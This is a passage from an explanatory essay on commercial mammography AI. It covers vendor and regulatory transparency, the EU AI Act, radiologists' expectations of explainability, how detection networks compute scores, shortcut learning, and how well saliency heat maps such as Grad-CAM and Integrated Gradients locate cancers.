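One author did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so the study probably missed some documents. The scores record only whether information exists, so a vendor could earn full marks for a false statement. Fehr and colleagues also point out that vendors may tell customers and regulators things they do not publish. A low score is therefore evidence that the public knows little, but weaker evidence about what a hospital could learn by asking before it signs a contract.

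Documents that pass through regulators have similar gaps. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the package inserts of 20 Japanese products, none of them for mammography. None of the inserts gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the tests of the software on its own, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

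In the United States, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographics for the patients in their studies, and 91.3% had no reported assessment of bias. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had complete public figures for sensitivity and specificity. ScreenPoint's summary for Transpara 2.1 is unusually informative by that standard.

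EUDAMED, Europe's public register of medical devices, listed only four of Fehr and colleagues' 14 products when they searched it in January 2023. More recently, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* described the register as still not filled, with no details of what products do or how their makers validated them.

### Vendors' reasons for withholding

Vendors mostly cite intellectual property as their reason for withholding information. A training set with reliable labels takes years and a lot of money to assemble, and a competitor who knew exactly how it was made could save some of that time and money. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, asks that the case for transparency be balanced against the loss of proprietary information, the loss of privacy and the risk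 of malicious attacks. Privacy is a real obstacle to releasing training images, since they are pictures of patients.

These are decent reasons for withholding the images and the weights, but much weaker ones for withholding the age range of the women in a test set or the makes of X-ray machine in the training data. Lunit has published the makes of machine in its training data and still sells its software.

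Fehr and colleagues suspect that vendors don't publish simply because nothing obliges them to. The public databases don't even have a field for training data. If they are right, some of this opacity may not be secrecy in Burrell's sense, since a company could leave a register entry empty without meaning to hide anything. The remedy in either case would be a legal duty to disclose.

### What the law requires

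According to Fehr and colleagues, American law puts no general duty on makers to inform the public about their products. The FDA publishes its summaries, and its action plan calls for "transparency to users" about how AI devices function. It has also issued guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a maker states in advance what it intends to change in later versions and how it will test the changes. Such plans would help with the problem of updates, but they were reported for only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024.

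The European Union's AI Act goes further, imposing its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For some time, lawyers disagreed about whether those duties also applied to medical devices, which already have their own regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that they do, and that the political agreement of May 2026 settled the question.

Article 13 of the Act covers what a maker must tell an organisation that uses its system, such as a hospital. The maker must design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions covering its intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and any changes planned in advance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. This includes most of what Blum and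 colleagues had trouble finding out. But the maker must give this information to the hospital, not to the public, so full compliance might barely change a score like Fehr and colleagues'.

Article 13 requires information that helps to explain an output, but only where applicable. It does not give the radiologist a right to know why the asymmetry scored 85.

Article 14 requires the maker to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act therefore links disclosure with education, since the hospital must assign people who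 can use the information the maker supplies.

None of these duties binds makers of medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, as the law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, the date is 2 December 2027. The Act's provisions on AI literacy have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

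Even in August 2028 the change may be gradual. Under Article 111, a system already on the market is exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design. An update like the one from Transpara 1.7 to 2.1, which introduced a new architecture, would seem to count as such a change, though a maker might argue otherwise. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

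### What radiologists know and what they ask for

Brady and colleagues call it "essential" to educate radiologists about the principles of AI and its limits and risks. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training to be radiologists) at hospitals in one metropolitan area. About 52% had no significant experience with machine learning, and only a few had applied it in research or in the clinic, though most had at least basic knowledge of statistics.

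Of the 46 respondents, 42 called explainability a necessary condition for trust. Asked what would make a model explainable, 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the residents chose a focus on relevant image features, while 79% of the senior radiologists and 65% of the residents chose heat maps. Among the senior radiologists, 86% chose standard terminology and scoring systems, such as BI-RADS, but none of the residents did. That gap is so wide that the two groups may have understood the option differently.

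Yet most respondents also thought they could use a model without explanations in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. This suggests that the demand for explanations is weaker than it appears from the 42 who tied trust to explainability. The two answers can still be consistent, since people use many things they do not fully trust. When asked how they judge a model's output, respondents ranked the model's performance first, its stated confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

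Many respondents also thought that a model would be more explainable if vendors were open about how they prepared the data and trained the model, including how they fine-tuned its settings. This openness would remedy secrecy, but a table of training settings would mean little to the roughly half of the sample who had no experience of machine learning. Senior radiologists were the most worried about biased data (86%, compared with 45% of residents), but only half of them believed that an explainable model would be better at revealing the bias.

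The sample is small and comes from a single city. Most respondents read scans of the abdomen or brain, usually CT or MRI, so breast radiologists may answer differently. The questionnaire also records what radiologists expect to do with an unexplained result, which may differ from what they do at work.

A breast radiologist should know how to interpret a score given the cancer rate among the women she screens, and that both the X-ray machine and the software version can shift the scores. This is closer to medical statistics than to programming, and she doesn't need to be able to read the code. A radiologist in the Swiss programme who knew that machines can shift scores might have asked whether a low score from the Philips machine was as reassuring as one from the Siemens, though she would have needed someone else to answer.

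### The asymmetry with full disclosure and good training

If the manufacturer disclosed everything it has and the radiologist were well trained, her question about the woman's previous mammogram would be easy to answer. Transpara 1.7 and the version of ProFound AI in the Swiss study could not compare examinations, but Transpara 2.1 can, so she could answer part of it from the version number. The manufacturer could also score the new images with and without the old ones and display the difference.

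If vendors disclosed more, the radiologist could better estimate how often marks like this one turn out to be cancer. In the Norwegian data, Transpara 2.1 gave its top score to 12,605 examinations. Screening found cancer in 689 of those women, and another 89 were diagnosed before the next round, for a total of about one in 16. From her training, she would know to prefer that figure to the 72% from the cancer-rich British test.

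The figure still covers all kinds of lesion. Larsen and colleagues report that 96 of the invasive cancers with a recorded appearance were asymmetries, and that version 2.1 gave 91 of them a score of 10, up from 81 with the old version. That is encouraging evidence that the software can catch such cancers. But to interpret a high score on an asymmetry, the radiologist would also need to know how many harmless asymmetries scored 10, which the study did not count. ScreenPoint tested so few asymmetries itself that it may not know either, and someone would have to collect more cases to find out.

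Full disclosure would usefully show whether the software had linked the mark to a region in the other view. It would not settle whether the asymmetry is a real lesion or a shadow of overlapping tissue, because that is a fact about the breast. The radiologist already knows from her medical training that she can settle this by recalling the woman and taking more images.

If the product were Lunit's, she would know from the documentation that the 85 was the highest pixel score and that the heat map showed where it lay. She would still not know what about the spot had raised the score, and having the network's weights would not help. The senior radiologists in Ketabi and colleagues' survey wanted an answer in terms of image features and standard vocabulary. A manufacturer can disclose such an answer only if its software produces one, and the closest thing in the four FDA summaries is a label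 for the type of lesion.

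## Why a detector's computation does not yield a radiologist's reasons

An engineer with full access to the software could recompute the score of 85 but could not say what about the faint asymmetry had raised it.

### From pixels to a score

In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) published the code and weights of a network built at New York University (NYU) from 229,426 screening examinations. The network takes the four standard images, each cropped to about 5.2 million pixels, so an examination enters it as about 20.8 million numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a study of 886,000 images, found that performance was best at the original resolution, though smaller images would need far less computation.

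The network is *convolutional*, meaning that its basic operation is to slide a small grid of weights, called a *filter*, across the image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have three rows, each containing the weights −1, 0 and 1. On a patch of tissue with uniform brightness, the products add up to 0. If the pixels in the left column have a brightness of 10 and those in the right column have 50, the result is 3 × (50 − 10) = 120. This filter responds to the left edge of anything bright. A programmer could have written it by hand, but training sets the network's weights, and the resulting filters may not have such a simple description.

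The results for all positions form a new grid, a *feature map*, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to all the previous layer's feature maps, so each new value depends on a wider area of the breast and on a mixture of earlier patterns. The NYU network repeats this through a stack of layers, then averages each final feature map over the whole image. This leaves 256 numbers for each view and discards most of the information about where the patterns were.

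The program joins the 256 numbers for the left breast to the 256 for the right, so that later layers can compare the two sides. Two more layers turn these 512 numbers into estimates of whether each breast has a benign finding and whether it has a malignant one. The program does this separately for the CC and MLO views, then averages the two sets of estimates.

In the final step, a network typically multiplies its last internal values by weights and adds them up. The sum, *z*, is called a *logit* and can be any positive or negative number. A function called the sigmoid converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

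*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. A manufacturer may then convert the result to its own scale.

The asymmetry the radiologist sees appears only on the MLO view, so she would search the matching part of the CC view for a faint counterpart. The NYU network makes no such search, because neither half receives the other's images. For such a breast, the MLO half might estimate 0.8 and the CC half 0.2, and the network would average them to 0.5.

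*An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (2020) compared several networks on the NYU data, including a newer one called GMIC.

| Network | Weights and similar values | Operations per examination | AUC for cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' network, images only | 6.1 million | 65 billion | 0.827 |
| GMIC, smallest version | 15.2 million | 122 billion | 0.913 |
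| ResNet-34, a general image network, adapted | 21.3 million | 1,625 billion | 0.889 |
| Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around lesions | 104.8 million | Not reported | 0.908 |

The program performs far more operations than the network has weights because it reuses each filter at every position. Someone who checked one operation a second would need about 2,000 years to check a single examination on the smallest of these networks.

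### What training rewards

After every four examinations, the training program adjusted the network's 6.1 million values to reduce the error in its outputs. Wu and colleagues measured the error with *cross-entropy*, which for a single label is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if a biopsy found cancer in the breast and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the network's estimate. When *y* is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. The program averages this loss over four labels, benign and malignant for each breast.

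The formula for the loss has no term for margins or shapes. If a unit that responded to spiculated margins lowered the loss, training would tend to strengthen it. But training would also tend to strengthen a unit that responded to a mixture of some spiculated margins, certain clusters of calcifications and a particular grain in the background, if that mixture lowered the loss more.

The labels also allow a network to use cues that radiologists cannot see. The NYU team gave radiologists the pathology reports and asked them to outline the biopsied lesions on the mammograms. In about a third of these examinations, the lesion had been found by ultrasound or MRI and was not visible on the mammogram even in hindsight. Those breasts were still labeled "benign" or "malignant" in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up visual clues to some of the benign findings anyway,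 and if it did, the radiologists would have no name for those clues.

Radiologists' judgement entered the training in two ways. The network started from weights fitted to BI-RADS assessments in an earlier round of training. A stronger version also received heat maps from a second network, which had been trained on small patches of mammogram labelled according to the radiologists' outlines. These maps raised the AUC of a group of five networks from 0.840 to 0.895. But the assessments and outlines recorded only conclusions and locations, and did not include the features that led the radiologists to them.

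### Asking the weights about one spot

The logit is a sum, so in one sense the engineer can answer "why this spot?" by listing what each term contributed. For example, unit 212 might have added 0.6 and unit 40 subtracted 0.3. This list is exact, but it doesn't help the radiologist unless someone can say what the units respond to. Unit 212's value is computed from the previous layer, so tracing it back produces a longer list of units that no one has interpreted.

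The radiologist could instead collect the mammograms on which unit 212 has its highest values and look for something they share. If every one contained a spiculated mass, he could reasonably conclude that the unit responds to spiculated masses. But *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) cites earlier research showing that single units in deep networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the mammograms might have no feature in common.

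Wu and colleagues were in the engineer's position when they examined nine breasts on which their network had been confidently wrong or had strongly disagreed with 14 human readers. For one breast with cancer, the readers gave an average probability of 0.698 and the network gave 0.044. The researchers thought the network may have missed the cancer because it looked highly suspicious only on the MLO view. For another breast with cancer, the readers' average was 0.071 and the network's score was 0.590. The researchers suggested that the readers might have been tired and paid too little attention to a less obvious finding.

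These guesses are sensible, but the people who built the network made them by comparing the images, heat maps and scores, much as a radiologist would. They did not cite any of the network's weights, although they had access to all of them.

### Blurring the mammograms

Experimenters can still test indirectly whether networks use the same information as radiologists, by removing something from the image and checking whose answers change. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues blurred images to remove fine detail.

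Ten radiologists read the same 720 NYU examinations. Each radiologist read each examination once, at one of nine levels of blur picked at random, and decided whether each breast contained a cancer. The blur affected detail on a scale of 0.17 millimetres at the mildest level and 4 millimetres at the most severe. Five copies of GMIC, trained from different random starting weights, scored every examination at all nine levels.

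Since no radiologist had read the same examination at two levels, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from everything else:

P(reader calls cancer) = σ(*b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*)

σ is the sigmoid function. The term *b* depends on the type of lesion, *μ* on the examination and *ν* on the individual reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term of interest is *γ*, the effect of a given amount of blur on a given type of lesion. If *γ* is negative, blurring made readers less inclined to call cancer. The researchers also measured how far apart the predictions for breasts with and without cancer remained.

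For calcifications, blurring made both the radiologists' and the networks' predictions less confident and worse at separating cancers from the rest, so Makino and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists and networks used different features. For soft-tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions), blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists' predictions but made the networks' predictions less confident and less accurate. This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion.

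Seven radiologists also marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the examinations. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions impaired the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions had a smaller effect. Much of the fine detail that affected the networks' predictions therefore lay outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

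The networks had never processed a blurred image in training, so they might have failed only because the images were unfamiliar. To check, the researchers trained new copies on blurred images. These separated the soft-tissue cancers about as well as the original networks had on sharp ones, so unfamiliarity accounts for most of the drop. The experiment suggests that more than one set of cues was good enough for the task, and that the networks trained on sharp images came to rely on a set that radiologists do without. It does not show that fine detail contains information about soft-tissue cancers that coarser features lack.

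In an earlier preprint of the same study, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the networks' soft-tissue cues "clearly spurious" and reported that networks and radiologists used different fine detail for calcifications too. The published version dropped both claims, which was probably wise, since a cue isn't spurious just because another one would have worked. There is also little evidence about the radiologist's kind of case. The 720 examinations included only 30 cases of malignant soft-tissue lesions, and only some of those were asymmetries. The result held for both Wu and colleagues' network and GMIC, but both came from NYU, and commercial products may behave differently.

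### Shortcuts that pay

A cue that radiologists ignore could be a real sign of disease that no one has yet described, or an accident of how the images were collected. Either can lower the loss, so training does not distinguish between them. Relying on the accidental kind is called *shortcut learning*.

Makino and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that based its predictions on differences between hospitals in how common the disease was, as well as on signs of pneumonia. According to their preprint, it performed substantially worse at outside institutions in three of five comparisons.

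Such a shortcut can score well. Suppose two hospitals each supply chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have pneumonia at the first hospital and 10 at the second. A program could ignore the lungs, recognise the hospital from a printed label or the scanner's typical contrast, and give every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low one. Its AUC would be about 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.5, no better than chance, within either hospital.

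Doctors can also introduce the misleading cue themselves. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks on the skin with melanoma. Surgeons presumably mark the moles that already worry them. When other researchers tested the classifier on outside data, its false positive rate rose by 40%.

A mammography network could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, the hospital that diagnosed most of the cancers in its training data also used a different make of X-ray machine. Testing the network on held-back images from the same hospitals would not expose the shortcut, because it would work on those images too. The Swiss finding that ProFound AI's scores varied by machine isn't evidence of such a shortcut, since the machines might have produced images unlike those in its training data.

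### Where learned features match clinical ones

Networks sometimes learn features that radiologists would recognise, even when they were not trained to find them. The best evidence concerns Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, Mirai encodes the four mammogram images, combines the encodings, predicts risk factors from them and then calculates a risk for each year.

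*Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* (2025) examined 512 of Mirai's internal features on 29,374 screening examinations from 10,415 women. The researchers compared where each feature responded on the mammogram with where the findings were. They selected 18 features that matched calcifications and 18 that matched masses, then predicted cancer from each set alone. The table gives the AUCs with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers women who screened negative and were not diagnosed within the following six months.

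| Features used | Cancer within one year, all screened women | Cancer within five years, screen-negative women |
|---|---|---|
| All of Mirai | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |
| 18 calcification features | 0.76 (0.73–0.80) | 0.66 (0.64–0.69) |
| 18 mass features | 0.74 (0.71–0.78) | 0.57 (0.54–0.60) |

Some features inside a network do correspond to terms in BI-RADS. Eighteen features that a radiologist could call "calcification" achieved most of the full network's performance at one year, and at five years the study found no evidence that they performed worse than the full network.

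When radiologists reviewed the calcification features, they confirmed that Mirai was using benign calcifications to predict risk. A radiologist who sees benign calcifications normally sends the woman back to routine screening, while Mirai could use the same calcifications to raise or lower its estimate of her future risk. This adjustment may be justified, since benign breast disease is associated with a higher risk of cancer.

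Newer work is consistent with Mirai's reliance on calcifications. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 20,187 Swedish examinations. Mirai detected in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, better than invasive ones (AUCs of 0.95 and 0.87). In situ cancers often show up as calcifications, which may explain the gap, though the study did not test this. Wang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a risk model trained on images with visible lesions may favour those easy markers and overlook subtler textures.

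The information a network uses can also depend on how far ahead it is predicting. Pesapane and colleagues describe a study by Klanecek and others that examined how a risk model behaved at different times before diagnosis. Up to about a year before diagnosis, the model's predictions seemed to depend on areas near the lesion, as a detector's would. More than three years before, they seemed to depend on general characteristics of the breast, such as density. This evidence comes from saliency maps and is only as reliable as they are.

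Nakka tried to separate the mixed signals inside Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports. He trained a second, smaller network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the 2,048 numbers at each position in the image as 16,384 numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each new number, or feature, would stand for a single thing. Keeping only about ten of the strongest features for each answer often recovered nearly all of the original accuracy in recognising masses or suspicious calcifications.

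Some of those features coincided with lesions, but one of the strongest responded to an area of background and stayed active whether or not the image contained suspicious calcifications. Nakka says that seven of the top ten calcification features overlapped strongly with the radiologists' outlines and that the mass features overlapped weakly. But his own localisation scores, which run from 0 to 1, were higher for masses. The ten mass features averaged about 0.17, even though three of them scored zero, and the ten calcification features averaged about 0.11. His claim about calcifications seems to rest on the example images he displays. The study is a single-author preprint and is weaker evidence than the work on Mirai.

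A developer can also build part of the match into the model's design. Wang and colleagues contrast Transpara's region-by-region scoring with Mirai and another public model, which they describe as fully "black-box". Transpara's detection model had an AUC of 0.92 on the Swedish examinations, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 for the public models. The models were trained on different data, so Transpara's design may not explain its higher AUC. A score for a region narrows the question for the radiologist, because she knows which patch of tissue the 85 refers to. She would still need a feature inside the network that corresponded to something she could check in that patch. The features matched in the Mirai study and in Nakka's were for calcifications and masses, not faint asymmetries.

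## Heat maps and what they show

Few of a detector's internal features match anything a radiologist can name, so developers often leave the network unchanged and run a separate procedure afterwards to produce a *post hoc explanation*. In mammography, this is most often a saliency map. A map drawn over the left breast might show the radiologist a red glow on the faint asymmetry. What she can conclude from it depends on how the software computed the map and how well similar maps have done in tests.

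### Computing a map

Many methods start from the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes when one number changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If brightening a pixel by one unit would raise the logit by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.002. Training uses gradients too, so developers already have the software to compute them.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, noticed that maps of raw pixel gradients show fine detail but look almost the same whether one asks about the cat or the dog in a photograph. Their own method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer instead. It gives each feature map *k* a weight, which is the average gradient of the score *z* over the map's *Z* positions:

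*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*z*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*

Here *Aᵏᵢⱼ* is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ *αₖAᵏ*)

Suppose there are only two feature maps and three positions. The first map has the values 0, 5 and 1 and a weight of 0.5. The second has the values 4, 0 and 2 and a weight of −0.3. The weighted totals are −1.2, 2.5 and −0.1. The method sets negative totals to zero, so the heat map's values are 0, 2.5 and 0. It highlights the middle position but does not show the evidence against cancer at the other two.

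Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the network's last feature maps are small. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, these were 14 by 14. Software usually enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, which makes the heat map look more precise than the underlying calculation.

*Integrated Gradients* assigns credit to individual pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. The program fades the real image in from the baseline, computes the gradients at each stage, averages them, and multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed:

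IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*

Here *F* is the network's output, *x* the image, *x′* the baseline, and *t* runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (the full image). The credits add up exactly to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called *completeness*. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, however the network uses it, because the first factor, the pixel's difference from the baseline, is zero. This favors white tissue, and lesions on a mammogram are mostly white. Some of the map's plausibility could come from that factor alone.

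*Occlusion* needs no gradients. The program covers one patch *w* of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

*S*(*w*) = *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x* with *w* covered)

Occlusion covers part of the image, runs the network, then moves the cover and repeats. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) blurred a window 12.5 mm wide and moved it in steps of 6 mm. For a breast that covers 198 square centimetres of the image, this takes about 550 runs of the network. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

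### A lesion with two sufficient signs

These methods can disagree completely about the same model, even when nothing has gone wrong with any of them. Take an invented detector that looks for a spiculated margin (*x*₁) and suspicious calcifications (*x*₂), each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

*z* = 4 · min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Either sign is enough to raise the score to 4, and the two together also give 4. A woman's lesion has both.

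Her signs add up to 2, well past the cap at 1, so a slight change in either one leaves the score at 4, and both gradients are 0. If the program occludes the margin, the calcifications alone still bring the sum to 1 and the score stays at 4. Occlusion therefore assigns 0 to the margin, and it assigns 0 to the calcifications for the same reason.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline with neither sign and fades both in together. At stage *t*, their sum is 2*t*. The gradient for each sign is 4 until *t* reaches one half, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 2, and each sign has changed by 1, so each gets a credit of 2. The credits add up to 4, as completeness requires.

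| Method | Credit for the margin | Credit for the calcifications |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one sign at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither sign | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with calcifications | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients summed along a path that adds the margin first | 4 | 0 |

All five rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows whether slightly more of a sign would change the score, and occlusion shows whether the score would fall if that sign were removed and the other remained. Integrated Gradients divides the score's whole rise from the baseline between the signs.

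A radiologist who saw the zeros might think that the detector had not used the lesion's two most alarming features. If she saw the twos, she might suppose that the score would fall to 2 without the calcifications, when it would stay at 4. She would want to know that either feature alone was enough for a score of 4, which neither map can show.

A cancer with several suspicious signs can therefore produce a weaker map than a cancer with one. If the lesion had only the spiculated margin, occluding it would lower the score by the full 4. The map also depends on window size, because covering both signs at once would reveal the whole drop. With Jaheen's settings, the window would often cover two signs 5 mm apart but never two signs 3 cm apart.

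Grad-CAM has the same problem. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were the averages of two final feature maps, the weights *αₖ* would both be 0 and the map would be blank. A real network's output is rarely perfectly flat, so a faint map is more likely. But some software rescales every map so that its highest value is 1, which makes a faint map look as vivid as any other.

The last two rows of the table depend on choices, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend in their case with axioms. One is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Plain gradients break this rule where the score has levelled off. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same credits, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that sum gradients along a single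 path, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles.

This is a good argument for the twos over the four and the zero. It does not settle which baseline to use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even the proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that needs both signs, with the score min(*x*₁, *x*₂). For *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the sign with the lower value. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics and averages over every order of adding the features, gives each sign half. They concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

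### What a test of a heat map can establish

Researchers have tested heat maps in several ways, and a good result on one test says little about the others.

| Property | What the researcher does | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Compares the map with the lesion as radiologists outlined it | The map points to the cancer |
| Faithfulness | Removes the highlighted pixels, or replaces the network's weights with random ones | The map depends on what the model computes |
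| Reliance on the lesion | Removes the lesion and watches the score | The model uses the cancer |

The usual measure of localisation is the *pointing game*. The researcher finds the hottest point on the map and counts a hit if it falls on the lesion, often with a small margin. The score is hits / (hits + misses).

A researcher can measure a model's reliance on the lesion without a heat map, by removing the lesion from the image and seeing how much the score changes. If a detector relied instead on the lead letters at the edge of the image, its score would hardly change. The pointing game could miss this problem, because although a faithful map would fail it, a map that simply marked bright spots would often pass.

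When a heat map does not highlight the cancer, either the map or the model may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish the two. They add that a network can legitimately use an object's surroundings. A network that recognised a cabbage butterfly in one of their photographs had also used the leaf the butterfly was sitting on.

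Many developers skip the tests. *HMC-net*, which presents a recent mammography model, concludes from its heat maps that the model concentrates on diagnostically significant areas, but pictures of heat maps can't establish that. *An attention-based transfer learning framework for breast cancer classification in mammography* is more careful and warns that the highlighted areas may not mark the disease precisely.

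In the systematic review by Pesapane and colleagues, nine of the 14 studies did more than judge explanations by how they looked. Seven measured some property of their explanations on their own data, and two checked whether the explanations held up on data from elsewhere. None of the 14 tested whether explanations helped radiologists. The review covered peer-reviewed articles found up to January 2026 and left out preprints and conference papers, so it misses some newer tests.

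### How often maps find the cancer

In 2021, Arun and colleagues published an influential early test of saliency maps, using chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. According to Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, the maps located disease less well than an average of the boxes that radiologists had drawn in the dataset. That average is the same for every patient, so it uses no information from the X-ray being explained.

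Cerekci and colleagues ran the pointing game on mammograms. They collected examinations from three centres, covering 1,496 women with cancer and 1,496 without. Three breast radiologists used the pathology reports to draw boxes around the cancers. The team trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on three quarters of the women and tested it on the remaining 748. The network detected 69% of the cancers, and 88% of the women it flagged had cancer.

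Grad-CAM's hottest point fell in or near a box in 41% of cases. The rates for two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, were 30% and 35%, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

When Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers that the network had detected, the figures hardly changed, at 41%, 31% and 36%, so overlooked cancers do not explain most of the misses. For about six in ten of the detected cancers, the hottest part of the Grad-CAM map was outside the cancer.

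The design may explain some of this. The researchers shrank each mammogram to 512 by 512 pixels, which removes much of the detail in calcifications. They also fed the two views of a breast into the network as two channels of one image. A standard ResNet-50 mixes its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM would produce one map for both views, even though a cancer rarely lies at the same spot in each. Other methods have scored higher on other data. Pesapane and colleagues cite a study by Mellado and others with pointing scores of 0.56 and 0.64. *Annotation-efficient, patch-based, explainable deep learning using curriculum method for breast cancer detection* instead measures overlap with the radiologists' boxes, which the review reports as 60% to 64%.

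A pointing score also needs to be compared with chance. In Jaheen's data the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast. If the lesion is round and points within 5 mm of it count as hits, the target covers roughly 3%. Scores of 30% to 60% are far better than random pointing, but still too low for a radiologist to treat the hottest point as the location of the cancer.

Another limitation of the pointing game for screening is that researchers play it only on breasts with cancer. A map of a healthy breast also has a hottest point, which may be just as red after rescaling. The 41% is the chance that the map's hottest point falls on the cancer when there is one. The chance that a red spot is a cancer would be far lower in a screening population.

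Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, compared whole regions instead of single points. They took mammograms of 191 Finnish women whose cancers screening had found and 191 healthy women matched for age and type of machine, and ran four published systems on them. For each system they drew a Grad-CAM map, kept the part above a threshold, and measured its overlap with the lesion using Dice's coefficient:

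Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

*A* is the highlighted area and *B* the lesion. The result is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't touch.

| System | AUC reported by its developers | AUC on the Finnish women | Median overlap with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End2End | 0.95 | 0.69 | 4.2% |
| Wu and colleagues' network | 0.89 | 0.57 | 38.0% |
| GMIC | 0.93 | 0.57 | 29.1% |
| GLAM | 0.88 | 0.53 | 10.8% |

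The system that detected cancer best had the lowest overlap. Pertuz and colleagues conclude that AI systems draw on information from large parts of the breast and do not use lesions as their main cue.

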